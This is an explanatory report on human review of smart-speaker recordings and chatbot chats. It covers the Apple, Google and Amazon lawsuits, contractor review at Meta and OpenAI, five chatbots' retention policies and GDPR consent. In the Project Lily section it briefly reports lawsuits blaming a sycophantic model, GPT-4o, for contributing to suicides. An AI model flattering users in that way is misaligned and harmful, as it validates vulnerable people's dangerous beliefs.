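In *Lopez v. Apple*, filed in 2019, users alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations after accidental activations and that Apple had shared the recordings with contractors. They also alleged that advertisers had used such conversations to target people, as Fortune (2025) reported when Apple agreed to settle for $95 million. Apple admitted no wrongdoing.

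There is little public evidence that devices listen to people's conversations to target advertising. In 2019 the Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) set up a laboratory to test complaints that people were seeing advertisements about things they had only discussed aloud. It reported that it could not prove any case of unauthorised microphone use by an app, though it could see less of what happened inside voice assistants because they are closed systems.

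The settlement covered people in the United States who had owned a Siri device between 17 September 2014 and the end of 2024 and whose device had activated by accident during a private conversation. They could claim up to $20 per device, with a limit of $100 in total. According to Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* (2026), about 2.19 million of an estimated 85.2 million eligible people claimed, and they received about $8 per device. If the whole fund had been divided among everyone eligible, each person's share would have been about $1.12 before legal costs.

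Judge Jeffrey White gave final approval to the $95 million Apple Siri settlement in mid-October 2025. *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million*, a notice by Lowey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives the date as 16 October. An appeal was filed in November but was dismissed within two weeks, and payments began around 23 January 2026, according to Claim Depot's *Apple Siri $95 Million Privacy Class Action Settlement*.

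According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Apple also had to confirm that it had deleted the Siri audio it collected before October 2019, and to publish a page explaining more fully what users agree to when they join its "Improve Siri" programme. These terms relate more directly to human review than the settlement payment does, but the opt-in was already more than five years old when the parties announced the settlement.

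### Google pays more to buyers than to people it recorded

The case against Google began in July 2019 and went further in court before it settled. The plaintiffs alleged that Google Assistant recorded people who had neither spoken the wake phrase nor pressed a button, and that Google sent such recordings to unauthorised contractors. They amended their complaint four times, and eight claims survived, including those under the Wiretap Act and Section 632 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*).

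In a class action, a few people can sue on behalf of many if the court agrees that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together. The plaintiffs proposed three classes: people who had bought Google's devices, people recorded through accidental activations, and people whose recordings Google had shared with a human reviewer. In December 2022 Judge Beth Labson Freeman certified only the class of buyers. Their claims were for breach of contract and unfair business practices, so the trial set for September 2025 would not have decided for a whole class whether Google wronged people by letting contractors hear their recordings.

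The parties settled for $68 million in January 2026. The settlement brought the other two groups back in, as a single privacy class that includes members of a user's household. It covers people whose communications Google Assistant obtained through an accidental activation, or disclosed to an outside review company, between May 2016 and March 2026. The court's official notice, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement*, sets out a points system for dividing the money:

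payment = F × p / P

F is the fund after costs and legal fees, p is the claimant's points, and P is the total points of all claimants. A claimant earns four points for each Google device they bought, up to three devices, and one point for belonging to the privacy class, however many recordings were involved.

A buyer whose speaker never misheard anything receives four times as much as a guest or flatmate whose bedroom conversation reached a contractor, even though the buyer suffered less harm to privacy. The difference reflects the strength of their claims in court, where the buyers had a certified class and the others did not.

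About 1.49 million people filed claims. Rijo reports expected payments of $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for the privacy class. Based on the buyers' figures, a point is worth about $4.60, so a person who claims only for having been recorded or reviewed can expect roughly $5. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million in fees and $1 million in costs, and each named plaintiff gets $5,000.

Freeman gave final approval on 13 October 2026. As of 19 October she had not yet entered the judgment required before any payment, and an appeal could delay payment further. Google denies wrongdoing, and according to the notice, the court did not decide who was right. The only benefits listed in the notice are payments from the fund, and they include no new limit on human review.

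### Alexa and the question of who consented

Alexa users sued Amazon in Seattle in June 2021. Their case, *Garner v. Amazon*, has produced the most detailed judicial reasoning on accidental activations, because Amazon has not settled. The plaintiffs object to human review among other practices, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the firms representing them.

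In July 2025 Judge Robert Lasnik let people who had registered an Alexa device sue Amazon as a class under Washington State's consumer-protection law. ConsumerAffairs put their number at tens of millions. Lasnik refused to certify a class of people who lived with a device somebody else had registered, because they had offered no method for working out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Amazon asked an appeals court to review the certification of the first class.

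On 31 March 2026 Lasnik dismissed the registered users' claim in *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026). A consumer suing under the Washington law must prove that an unfair or deceptive practice in trade affected the public interest and caused an injury to their business or property. Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed when people registered that accidental activations occur, and that its online FAQ had mentioned human review since at least 2019. He was willing to assume that its disclosures about review had been misleading some of the time.

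The claim failed on injury and causation. Amazon produced undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed any accidental recording from the named plaintiffs' accounts. The part of the claim about Amazon keeping and using such recordings before 2019 failed because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures they called misleading, so the disclosures could not have caused them a loss.

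That the plaintiffs' recordings had escaped review is not surprising. Evidence in the case suggested one to three accidental activations per device each month. An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and it wrongly decides that it has about once in a million. That gives 2.4 accidental recordings a month, or about 29 a year. Amazon has never said exactly what share of recordings people review. If it were 0.2 percent, the figure that Apple and Google gave, and the selection were random, the chance that somebody reviewed at least one of a device's accidental recordings in a year would be

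P = 1 − 0.998²⁹ ≈ 5.6 percent

That group would include about 560,000 of ten million devices, but a handful of plaintiffs could easily fall outside it. Human review at a low rate is therefore hard to challenge in this kind of lawsuit, because few of the many people affected can prove that they were, and the records that would show it belong to the company.

The order also gives a better idea of how common accidental recordings are than the press could in 2019. About 1 percent of Alexa's recordings were accidental, compared with up to 15 percent of the Google clips in VRT's unrepresentative sample. Amazon chose not to tell the public that accidental activations were "very rare", because most people would eventually experience one.

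Some of the unregistered plaintiffs did better, and their claims depended largely on consent. Lorlie Tesoriero lived with an Alexa device that her husband had set up. Amazon argued that she had consented because she used the device, had created a voice profile and could have read Amazon's policies. Lasnik agreed with respect to her deliberate commands, because a person who speaks to a device that works by recording accepts the recording. He added that the wiretap claim depended on whether she had consented to being recorded, not on what happened to the recording afterwards. On that reasoning, a person who deliberately asks Alexa a question cannot use Washington's wiretap law to object that a grader later listened to the recording.

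Lasnik treated her conversations with her husband differently. From her point of view they involved no technology, and he held that policies published somewhere on the internet did not give her notice. He also rejected Amazon's argument that a speaker is not "designed to record" talk it picks up by mistake. The speaker is designed to record speech, and under Washington law it does not matter that a particular recording was inadvertent. Amazon may still show that some recordings are too short or garbled to count as conversations, but that requires reviewing each one.

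Lasnik limited this victory by holding that Tesoriero had consented to any accidental recordings made after the lawsuit began, because by then she knew about them and continued to live with the device. Under this rule, news reports about accidental activations strengthen the company's position against people who read them and keep the speaker. The rule also assumes that a person can get rid of a speaker that belongs to someone else in the household.

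Another plaintiff, Michael McNealy, lost his claim because he had bought the device with his wife and let her register it for both of them, which bound him to the terms she accepted. Two others, from Florida and Maryland, can pursue claims under their own states' wiretap laws, mainly because Amazon had not analysed those laws separately. They and Tesoriero can also pursue their federal wiretap claims. At trial, a jury or judge will have to decide whether Amazon's recordings were intentional, given that it sold the devices knowing their error rate.

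In April 2026, the registered users asked Lasnik to reinstate their claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Alexa Users Seek To Revive Class Deception Claims*). Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the latest step reported (Law360, *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*), and no one has received any money.

A separate Illinois class action concerns the voiceprints that Alexa uses to recognise speakers, rather than human review. The parties were scheduled to mediate on 29 October 2026, according to Levine (2025) in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*.

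### The federal case over children's recordings

In May 2023, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, sued Amazon, largely under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. That law requires companies to delete data about children under 13 when a parent asks, and to keep it no longer than reasonably necessary. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and sometimes kept transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings.

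Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million civil penalty, which went to the government rather than to families. It also agreed to delete children's inactive accounts and certain recordings, and not to use data to improve its products after a customer had asked for that data to be deleted. The case was about how long Amazon kept recordings rather than who listened to them, but it still affects human review because graders cannot be given a recording that the company has deleted.

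The plaintiffs in *Garner* made a similar complaint about transcripts, but it failed because none of them alleged that they had tried to delete a recording. The government could bring its case without identifying a parent who had lost money.

### What each route achieved

| Action | Time taken | Money | Change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg procedure against Google | About three weeks after the leak | None | Pause across the EU for at least three months |
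| French complaint about Siri | Open since February 2025 | None so far | None so far |
| *Lopez v. Apple* | Six years to final approval | $95 million, about $8 per device | Confirmed deletion of old audio; clearer explanation of the opt-in |
| Google Assistant case | Seven years to final approval | $68 million, about $2 to $56 per claimant | None listed in the court's notice |
| *Garner v. Amazon* | Open since June 2021 | None so far | None so far |
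| Federal children's case | Settled when filed, May 2023 | $25 million to the government | Deletion of some children's data; limits on using deleted data |

Hamburg's data protection authority was the fastest to act by years, and the only authority to tell a company publicly that it needed users to opt in before it resumed review. It got no compensation for users and had little power to go further. The American lawsuits produced payments, but most people eligible for one in the Apple case never claimed it, and the amounts are small enough that a company could treat them as a cost of doing business. The lawsuits may have had some effect while they were pending, since a company facing a wiretap claim has a reason to ask for consent, but nobody can separate that from the effect of the embarrassing press reports.

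None of these proceedings has produced a ruling on whether human review is itself lawful. Hamburg's demand for an opt-in is a regulator's opinion that no court has tested. Lasnik's order is the closest American equivalent, but it decides only the narrower questions of whether Amazon deceived its customers about review and whether they were harmed. A company that clearly discloses review could satisfy his reasoning while leaving it on by default, as Amazon does, but that default would not satisfy Hamburg.

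A French trial could bring a judgment on the listening itself, but it would concern graders who worked on Siri in 2019, before Apple asked users for permission. The court could condemn that practice without deciding how much companies must tell users when they ask for permission, or how freely users must be able to choose.

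## How chatbot conversations reach human reviewers today

Chatbot review largely avoids the accidental recordings that caused much of the outrage in 2019, because people rarely type messages by accident. But they deliberately tell chatbots things that a smart speaker would rarely have picked up.

### What a reviewer can learn from a conversation

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) imagines the same worried person using a search engine and a chatbot. He types "symptoms headache nausea" into the search engine, but he tells the chatbot that the symptoms have lasted three weeks, that he is terrified, that his wife doesn't know because she is already worried about her mother's diagnosis, and that he can't afford a specialist until next month. Anyone who reads the chatbot conversation also learns about his wife and her mother, who may never have used the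 chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that such confidences are common. Christakis cites a 2024 Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 American consumers, in which 62 percent of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. He also cites Mireshghallah and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT conversations that users had shared and found that a substantial proportion contained identifying details, health information or professional secrets. People presumably share their less private conversations, so the proportion could well be higher among unshared ones.

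Reviewers may also see files and photos that users upload. Google lists chats imported from other AI services among the data Gemini collects, and reviewers see some of that data, so a Google reviewer may read a conversation that a user had with another company's chatbot.

Google warns that Gemini, too, may activate by accident, and that if it responds, it treats the recording like any other request. By default, Google does not improve its services using the audio or the video and screens that people share in Gemini Live, the spoken version of the chatbot. But the transcripts fall under the general setting for chats, and Google uses transcripts of accidental recordings to reduce accidental activations. A reviewer may therefore read what someone said near a phone without having access to the audio.

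The stored memory is the biggest change from 2019. ChatGPT keeps a summary of a user's past conversations and can draw on it when answering a new one. Schneier on Security's *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who explained how paying users could get ChatGPT to print this summary. The prompt listed four kinds of information to include: how the user likes to be answered, notable topics from past conversations, "helpful user insights", and data about how they use the service. The summary that OpenAI's contractors see above a prompt may be shorter, but it also gives them information from conversations other than the one they are reviewing.

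Graders have a reason to want background information about the user. If ChatGPT recommends a vegetarian restaurant because the user mentioned their diet in March, a grader who sees only the current question can't tell whether the recommendation was thoughtful or random. Siri graders received location and contact details in 2019 for much the same reason. The more an assistant adapts its answers to a person, the more a reviewer has to know about that person to judge them. This makes it harder to hide the user's identity, because a conversation that would be anonymous by itself may identify them when it comes with a list of their other interests and a hint of where they live.

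### Meta's contractors

In August 2025, Business Insider published interviews with four people who had reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots. Smith (2025) summarised their account in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. Meta had hired them through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to help train AI. Outlier belongs to the data company Scale AI.

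The contractors said users gave Meta's AI their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Many wrote to it as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and some sent selfies and explicit photos. The contractors also said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar projects for other Silicon Valley companies.

That comparison is more useful than the anecdotes because the same people had seen several companies' data and presumably judged it by the same standard. It can't establish a rate, and it has at least two possible explanations. Meta may have removed less from the conversations than its competitors did, or its users may have revealed more because they could talk to the chatbot in the same apps they use to write to friends.

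A Meta spokesperson told Smith that the company has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and instructs them how to handle any personal information they come across. If contractors receive such instructions, that is an improvement on 2019, when Apple's Siri graders had no procedure for sensitive recordings. But the spokesperson acknowledged that contractors on personalisation projects may access certain personal information, in line with Meta's privacy policy and AI terms. Personalisation would also explain ChatGPT's memory summaries.

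Identifying details are particularly hard to remove from photos. Software can recognise a phone number by its pattern and delete it without making the rest of the message useless to a grader. But if a user sends a selfie and asks whether a haircut suits them, the grader needs to see the face, which also identifies the user.

### Project Lily

A year later, on 14 September 2026, the news site 404 Media published Cox's report that hundreds of contractors were doing similar work at OpenAI, which calls the work Project Lily.

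The leaked documents describe contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop anthropomorphising itself. A chatbot anthropomorphises itself when it presents itself as a person, for example by telling a grieving user that it remembers losing its own father. Both faults are hard to judge from a single reply. "You're right to trust your instincts" is harmless advice about a paint colour, but it may be dangerous if the user wrote twenty messages earlier that their family is plotting against them. This is a better argument for showing reviewers whole conversations than any the companies gave in 2019 for showing them voice clips.

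The work also matters for users' safety. Cox notes that several lawsuits blame a sycophantic earlier model, GPT-4o, for contributing to suicides. Conversations with people in distress are probably among the most useful for correcting this behaviour, and they are also among those users would least want a stranger to read.

Cox asked someone who works with the prompts whether ChatGPT users knew that people were reading their chats. The worker doubted it: "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere" analysing them. This is one worker's impression, but OpenAI did little to contradict it. According to Constantin, 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page.

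OpenAI states on its current help page about consumer data that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. But a user could easily miss this by reading only OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, whose August 2026 version explains that ChatGPT learns from people's conversations without mentioning that anyone reads them.

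The two accounts of how much reviewers see are also hard to compare. OpenAI writes that it may send "select portions of content" to service providers for annotation, while Cox found that contractors may read whole conversations. Both can be true, since one conversation is a small portion of everything a user has typed. OpenAI also says that a "limited number" of people have access, which could mean hundreds of contractors.

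Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve Claude. Constantin reported that it reviews chats only from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. Christakis, however, counts Claude among the services that train on consumers' chats by default, as it has done since Anthropic changed its policy in September 2025. If users find the setting already on, some of them may simply not have switched it off.

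Soon after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, and that OpenAI therefore misled them about the privacy of their conversations.

"Millions" is plausible. Suppose that 300 contractors each read 40 conversations a day and work 230 days a year. Together they would read

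300 × 40 × 230 = 2.76 million conversations a year

The inputs are guesses that fit "hundreds of contractors", and the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Cox puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 900 million. If every conversation in this example came from a different user, reviewers would read a conversation from about 0.3 percent of users in a year. OpenAI could therefore be reading a very large number of private conversations, even though it would probably not read any from a particular user.

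This could cause the two plaintiffs the same trouble the Alexa owners had in *Garner v. Amazon*, where the registered users' claim failed partly because nobody had reviewed the accidental recordings from the named plaintiffs' accounts. Other laws may not require proof of human review. The evidence also differs, because OpenAI states that it monitors and logs all access to user content. Those logs might show whether a contractor opened a plaintiff's chat, unless OpenAI had already unlinked the chat from the account.

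### Five chatbots compared

Leaks reveal what happened at one company at one time. Christakis compared the policies, help pages and on-screen notices of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood between 1 and 23 February 2026. He did not audit what the companies do with the data. He left out Meta AI because it is built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and also depends on their data practices. The comparison therefore does not cover the company whose contractors complained most about unredacted data.

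The table below follows his comparison for Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's help page as of December 2026, and from Cox's report for what reviewers see. The Gemini entries come from Google's help page as of May 2026.

| Chatbot | Why people may read chats | Separation from the account | How long reviewed chats last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Abuse and security incidents; support and faults; legal matters; improving models | Reviewers see no username; OpenAI tries to remove personal details | No period stated; de-identified chats can outlast deletion |
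| Gemini | Improving Google's services and models; safety and breaches of its terms; handling feedback | Google disconnects chats before sending them to outside contractors | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Claude | Safety and abuse; security incidents; improvement, depending on settings and feedback | Anthropic unlinks chats from the user ID before review | Feedback up to five years; deleted chats normally go within 30 days |
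| Grok | Improving the model; security incidents and misuse; legal obligations | None described | No separate period stated |
| DeepSeek | Security and operations, in general terms | None described | No clear period stated |

The companies give broadly similar purposes for human review, except DeepSeek, whose stated purposes are too vague to tell a user much. The separation of chats from users' accounts varies more. Google promises to disconnect chats from accounts before sending them to its service providers, but the "human reviewers" in its notice also include people who don't work for those providers, and Google doesn't make the same promise about them.

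Apart from Claude's five years for feedback, Gemini has the longest retention period that a provider states specifically for chats reviewed for improvement. Google is not necessarily the worst of the five, because OpenAI, xAI (which makes Grok) and DeepSeek publish no period and may keep reviewed chats for a shorter time or for much longer. Google has at least committed to a period that a regulator could check. Anthropic also gives more detail than most, including longer periods for chats that its safety systems flag.

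People who use Grok through the social network X, as many do, have also accepted unusually broad terms. Since 15 January 2026, those terms have counted prompts and the chatbot's outputs as user content. They grant X a licence to use that content for any purpose, including training AI. The licence gives X contractual permission to use the text, but any use must still comply with data-protection law, and users cannot tell from the licence how likely a person is to read their conversations.

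None of the five providers gives users a practical way to find out whether their chats have been selected for human review. Christakis found that companies describe the reviewed chats as a limited subset but rarely explain when a particular chat is included. Google says only that people review "a subset of chats", although in 2019 it published the percentage of voice recordings that were reviewed.

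### Why deleting a chat may not delete the reviewed copy

The effect of deleting a chat depends on when the user deletes it, although most people would expect deletion to work after they have said too much.

A new chat is stored in the user's account under an account identifier. If the user deletes the chat before the provider selects it for review, the provider can remove it and no reviewer will receive it. Once the provider has selected the chat, there is a second copy, and the provider removes the account identifier from that copy before an outside contractor sees it. If the user later asks to delete everything in the account, the provider's systems can't find the copy because it no longer has the identifier.

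If a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, deleting the chat does not delete the reviewed copy. Google can keep that copy for up to three years, twice the default period for an ordinary chat. It also keeps related data, such as the user's language, device type and location information.

OpenAI has a similar exception. It deletes cleared chats within 30 days unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons, or has already de-identified and separated them from the account. The exception does not mention human review, but it would cover a chat that OpenAI had de-identified and separated from the account for reviewers. Unlike Google's, the exception sets no limit on how long OpenAI may keep the separated copy.

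Anthropic's stated policy gives users more control over deletion than Google's. Christakis notes that Anthropic may keep de-identified training chats for five years unless the user deletes the conversation or account. If this exception covers copies already separated from the account, Anthropic must have some way to match them to the person who wrote them. A provider can do this by giving each copy a random code and storing the key where reviewers can't see it. The provider can then delete the copy at the user's request, but it can also trace the copy back to the user, and Google's method prevents both.

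Turning off Gemini's Keep Activity setting or using OpenAI's opt-out affects only future conversations and does not remove a chat that is already in a reviewer's queue. A user's surest option is to open a temporary chat before typing. OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models but may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours and does not train its models on them. If a ChatGPT user later saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary chat under the account's usual settings.

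### How feedback reopens a chat to review

OpenAI says it may use an entire conversation for training if the user rates a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, even if that user has opted out. When a Gemini user submits feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Specially trained teams review the feedback, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years.

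It is sensible to collect some context, because an engineer can learn almost nothing from a thumbs-down alone, and the fault may lie in something the chatbot misunderstood ten messages earlier. But 24 hours is a crude measure of what is relevant. If someone asks Gemini about a lump in the morning and complains about a bad recipe that evening, reviewers could see both chats under Google's rule. Feedback also tends to come from conversations that went badly, as the recordings sent to voice graders in 2019 often did, so this exception probably supplies some of the material that companies most want to study.

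Christakis recommends that a click not override an account-wide opt-out or, failing that, that the provider show a notice the user can't miss before treating the conversation as available. The second option would be a small burden on providers. Users who wanted to help could still do so, and could first check what else was in the conversation.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on the full environments in which the agent works. Opting out of training in ChatGPT does not change this setting, so programmers who do so have to check Codex as well.

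### Business accounts

Most of this applies only to personal accounts. Unless an organisation chooses to share its data, OpenAI does not use content from business, education and healthcare workspaces, or from software that connects directly to its models, to improve those models. Google likewise applies different terms to some work and school accounts. Christakis left business services out of his comparison for this reason, and cites research by King and colleagues that found training on users' chats by default is largely confined to consumer products.

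The same text can therefore be treated differently depending on which account someone uses. If a doctor describes a patient's symptoms in a hospital's ChatGPT workspace, OpenAI excludes the conversation from model improvement unless the hospital has agreed to share it. If the patient describes the same symptoms at home, OpenAI can review the conversation for model improvement unless the patient has opted out or opened a temporary chat. The patient probably knows less about these terms than the hospital, which likely has lawyers who read its contract.

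An organisation's own administrators may still have access to ChatGPT conversations on a business account, according to an analysis by the company NordVPN that Christakis cites. An employee who uses such an account to ask about a health problem may avoid OpenAI's graders, but the employer may still be able to read the conversation.

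## What notice and consent can cover

A patient who describes symptoms to ChatGPT at home has accepted OpenAI's terms and probably left the training setting unchanged. European data-protection law requires more than that for consent to review. Article 4 of the GDPR defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the controller must be able to prove the person consented.

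### Testing the "help improve the model" switch

Most chatbots have a setting such as "Help Improve Claude" or "Improve the model for everyone", and most providers turn it on by default. A user who never opens the settings has taken no affirmative action and so has not given unambiguous consent. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, rule out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes, and the EU's Court of Justice rejected a pre-ticked box in the Planet49 case in 2019. Providers must also be able to prove consent, and a record that the setting is on doesn't prove it, because the user may never have seen the setting.

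Anthropic made its switch more visible than most. According to Christakis, existing users saw it when they had to accept new terms in September 2025, and new users see it when they sign up. But the switch was on by default, so users who accepted the terms without changing it had only left a pre-ticked box as it was.

Providers don't generally claim that these switches amount to consent. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 documents from six American developers and found that every company that mentioned the GDPR relied on legitimate interests, a legal basis that does not require consent. The conditions for consent are still a good test of how much choice a switch gives people, and they bind any provider that relies on a European user's consent.

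Consent must be specific. European regulators' guidelines on voice assistants call for a separate opt-in for each purpose, according to *Virtual voice assistants and personal data protection*, a summary by the law firm Licks Legal. A single "help improve" switch can cover training the next model, adjusting its behaviour, building safety classifiers and finding faults in the product. It can also cover both a program processing the text and a stranger reading it, so a user can't agree to only the program. If Claude's switch is off, Anthropic may keep a chat that the user doesn't delete for 30 days; if it is on, for up to five years.

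Consent is not freely given if a person suffers for refusing. Gemini's Keep Activity setting controls both whether Google saves a user's chats and whether it may use them to improve its services. Someone who returns every week to the same conversation about a chronic illness has to let Google use it for that purpose or lose it. Outside the European Economic Area and the UK, turning the setting off also disables features that depend on saved chats, such as personalisation. Saving chats doesn't have to be tied to this use, since ChatGPT users can switch off training and keep their history.

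Informed consent requires users to know what they are agreeing to. In its label, OpenAI tells users that sharing content makes ChatGPT better "for you and everyone who uses it", but not that people may read the content. King and colleagues object that this wording is meant to make users feel guilty about refusing. That pressure is fairly mild, and failing to mention human review seems the more serious fault. OpenAI discloses human review elsewhere, but King and colleagues found descriptions of its data practices spread over at least six documents.

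Of the requirements for consent, the switch best meets the one on withdrawal, because turning it off is as easy as turning it on. But turning it off mainly protects future chats, and Anthropic warns that it may not affect training already under way. Under Article 7, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, but a controller that relied on consent can't keep using the data without another legal basis. Google could not apply that rule to a reviewed chat that it had already disconnected from the user's account.

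Users can also reverse an opt-out by accident. At both OpenAI and xAI, rating a single reply can allow the company to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had refused. xAI explains this on a help page but not next to the opt-out switch. Clicking a thumbs-up is an affirmative action, but it shows only that the user liked an answer, which is a poor basis for concluding that they also want to share the messages before it.

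### What users know and accept

Even a well-designed switch depends on people knowing what it controls. *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub, 2018) is based on interviews in the summer of 2017 with 17 smart speaker owners and 17 people who had decided not to get one. The owners had few privacy worries, partly because they thought they were too uninteresting to spy on or that no company could store so much audio. They rarely used the mute button or looked at their recording logs.

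In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers about recordings from their own devices. Almost half did not know that the company kept recordings permanently, and 56 percent did not know they could look through them. Only a quarter had ever done so. Since many owners don't know about such controls, offering them is weak evidence that owners accept what happens to their recordings.

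Chatbot users seem more suspicious but not much better protected. *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (Ive, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 people, whose main worry was not knowing who had access to their data. Only 24 percent took more than one measure to protect themselves when chatting. Christakis cites the study's finding that 76 percent lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks, but that is about 31 people, mostly students and staff from one university's computer-science circles.

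In their experiment, Ive's team asked participants about subjects such as their pets or their graduation, once on a form and once through a chatbot. Participants gave the chatbot longer answers, averaging 396 characters compared with 254 on the form, and told it more than the questions required. The researchers had promised that the conversations would stay private, which may have encouraged this. If chatting itself leads people to disclose more, someone who chooses a privacy setting on the first day can't foresee what they will later share.

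Two American surveys from 2026 covered human review along with other privacy issues. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 adults, 43 percent knew none of six facts about chatbot privacy, one of which was that employees can review chats. DuckDuckGo sells a rival private chat service and benefits from such a finding. Martin's *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* reports a survey for a marketing site in which about 39 percent of AI users assumed their chats were private, while 40 percent suspected that companies might save or review them. The second answer doesn't separate storing a chat from reading it. Staff review ranked below data breaches, the sale of data, public exposure and government access among these users' fears.

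The best evidence on what people accept comes from Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. They gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which an organisation or a university researcher received the user's conversations. Seven details varied at random, including who received the data, why, and whether the user had agreed. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.

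Not telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points compared with asking for consent beforehand. Telling the user without asking changed it by only 0.4 points. Ratings were low throughout, so this small difference doesn't show that notice is enough. In the study's baseline scenario, the user had consented and a hospital received anonymised conversations, with personal details removed, to improve people's experience with AI. The estimated rating was still only 41. Most of the participants' objection remained even with every safeguard the researchers tested, so better notices are unlikely to remove it.

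### Why a human reader bothers people more than a program

Malkin and colleagues asked the owners how they would feel if a computer program or an employee checked a particular recording for quality. The owners found the program unacceptable for 15.3 percent of recordings and the employee unacceptable for 31.3 percent. They did not object to an employee checking the rest, many of which were requests for music or changes to the volume. The researchers ran the survey before the 2019 disclosures, so press coverage of Alexa's reviewers could not have influenced the answers.

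The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain the difference. Under this theory, whether a transfer of information is appropriate depends on the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Tran and colleagues list five things that matter: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions of the transfer. A patient expects a doctor to show a scan to a specialist, but would object if the doctor showed the same scan to the patient's employer, because the employer is the wrong recipient.

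A person who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing rash expects a machine to process the question and answer it. When a grader reads the same question, both the recipient and the purpose have changed. The grader can also recognise the user, judge them or repeat the story, which people have learned to fear from others. Amazon's reviewers shared amusing clips with colleagues. Some users confide in a chatbot only because no person is involved, and human review removes that condition. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32 percent of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone such as a close friend, a parent or a doctor.

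Tran's results do not contradict this, because the study did not compare people with programs. Its recipients were all organisations or university researchers, and it made no detectable difference whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a technology company. Malkin's comparison is more relevant, but it concerns short voice commands, and nobody seems to have repeated it with chatbot conversations.

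The theory explains why human review and automated processing need separate permission, and why consent to "processing" is a poor substitute for consent to being read by a person. It does not imply that human review always does more harm. A program can use a chat to choose advertisements or train a model that millions of people use, while a grader may forget the chat within hours.

### People who never see the switch

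The owner of a smart speaker can consent to human review of their own voice, but even perfect consent does not cover a flatmate or a dinner guest. About a third of Americans say they have a smart speaker (Pew Research Center, 2026), so people visiting friends will often talk near one that somebody else set up.

The European guidelines don't treat an accidental activation as consent, even from the owner. According to Licks Legal, the guidelines recommend filtering out background voices and immediately deleting any recording that a reviewer recognises as accidental, without using it for any purpose. Google uses transcripts of accidental Gemini recordings to make such recordings rarer. The recommendation would rule this out, although it could help the people recorded, and an engineer can't easily fix a false trigger without knowing what caused it. Asking volunteers for examples would avoid the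 conflict, though it would probably take longer.

Some owners also want recordings of other people deleted. When Malkin's team asked participants whether they would delete particular recordings, 52 chose at least one. Seven of them gave a child's voice as a reason, and four mentioned guests. One participant was "kind of shocked" to hear a son's voice.

Where a service relies on a child's consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation below the age of 16, although countries may lower the limit to 13. A 15-year-old can therefore consent in some European countries but not in others. *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), Stanford HAI's summary of King's study, is too broad for Europe when it states that children can't legally consent to the use of their data. King's team found that Google would train on teenagers' chats only if they opted in, and that Microsoft excluded users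 under 18 from training. Anthropic did not accept users under 18 but did not verify users' ages. OpenAI and Meta accepted users from the age of 13 and did not say that they treated teenagers' chats differently, so the team inferred that both probably trained on them by default. These policies date from May 2025.

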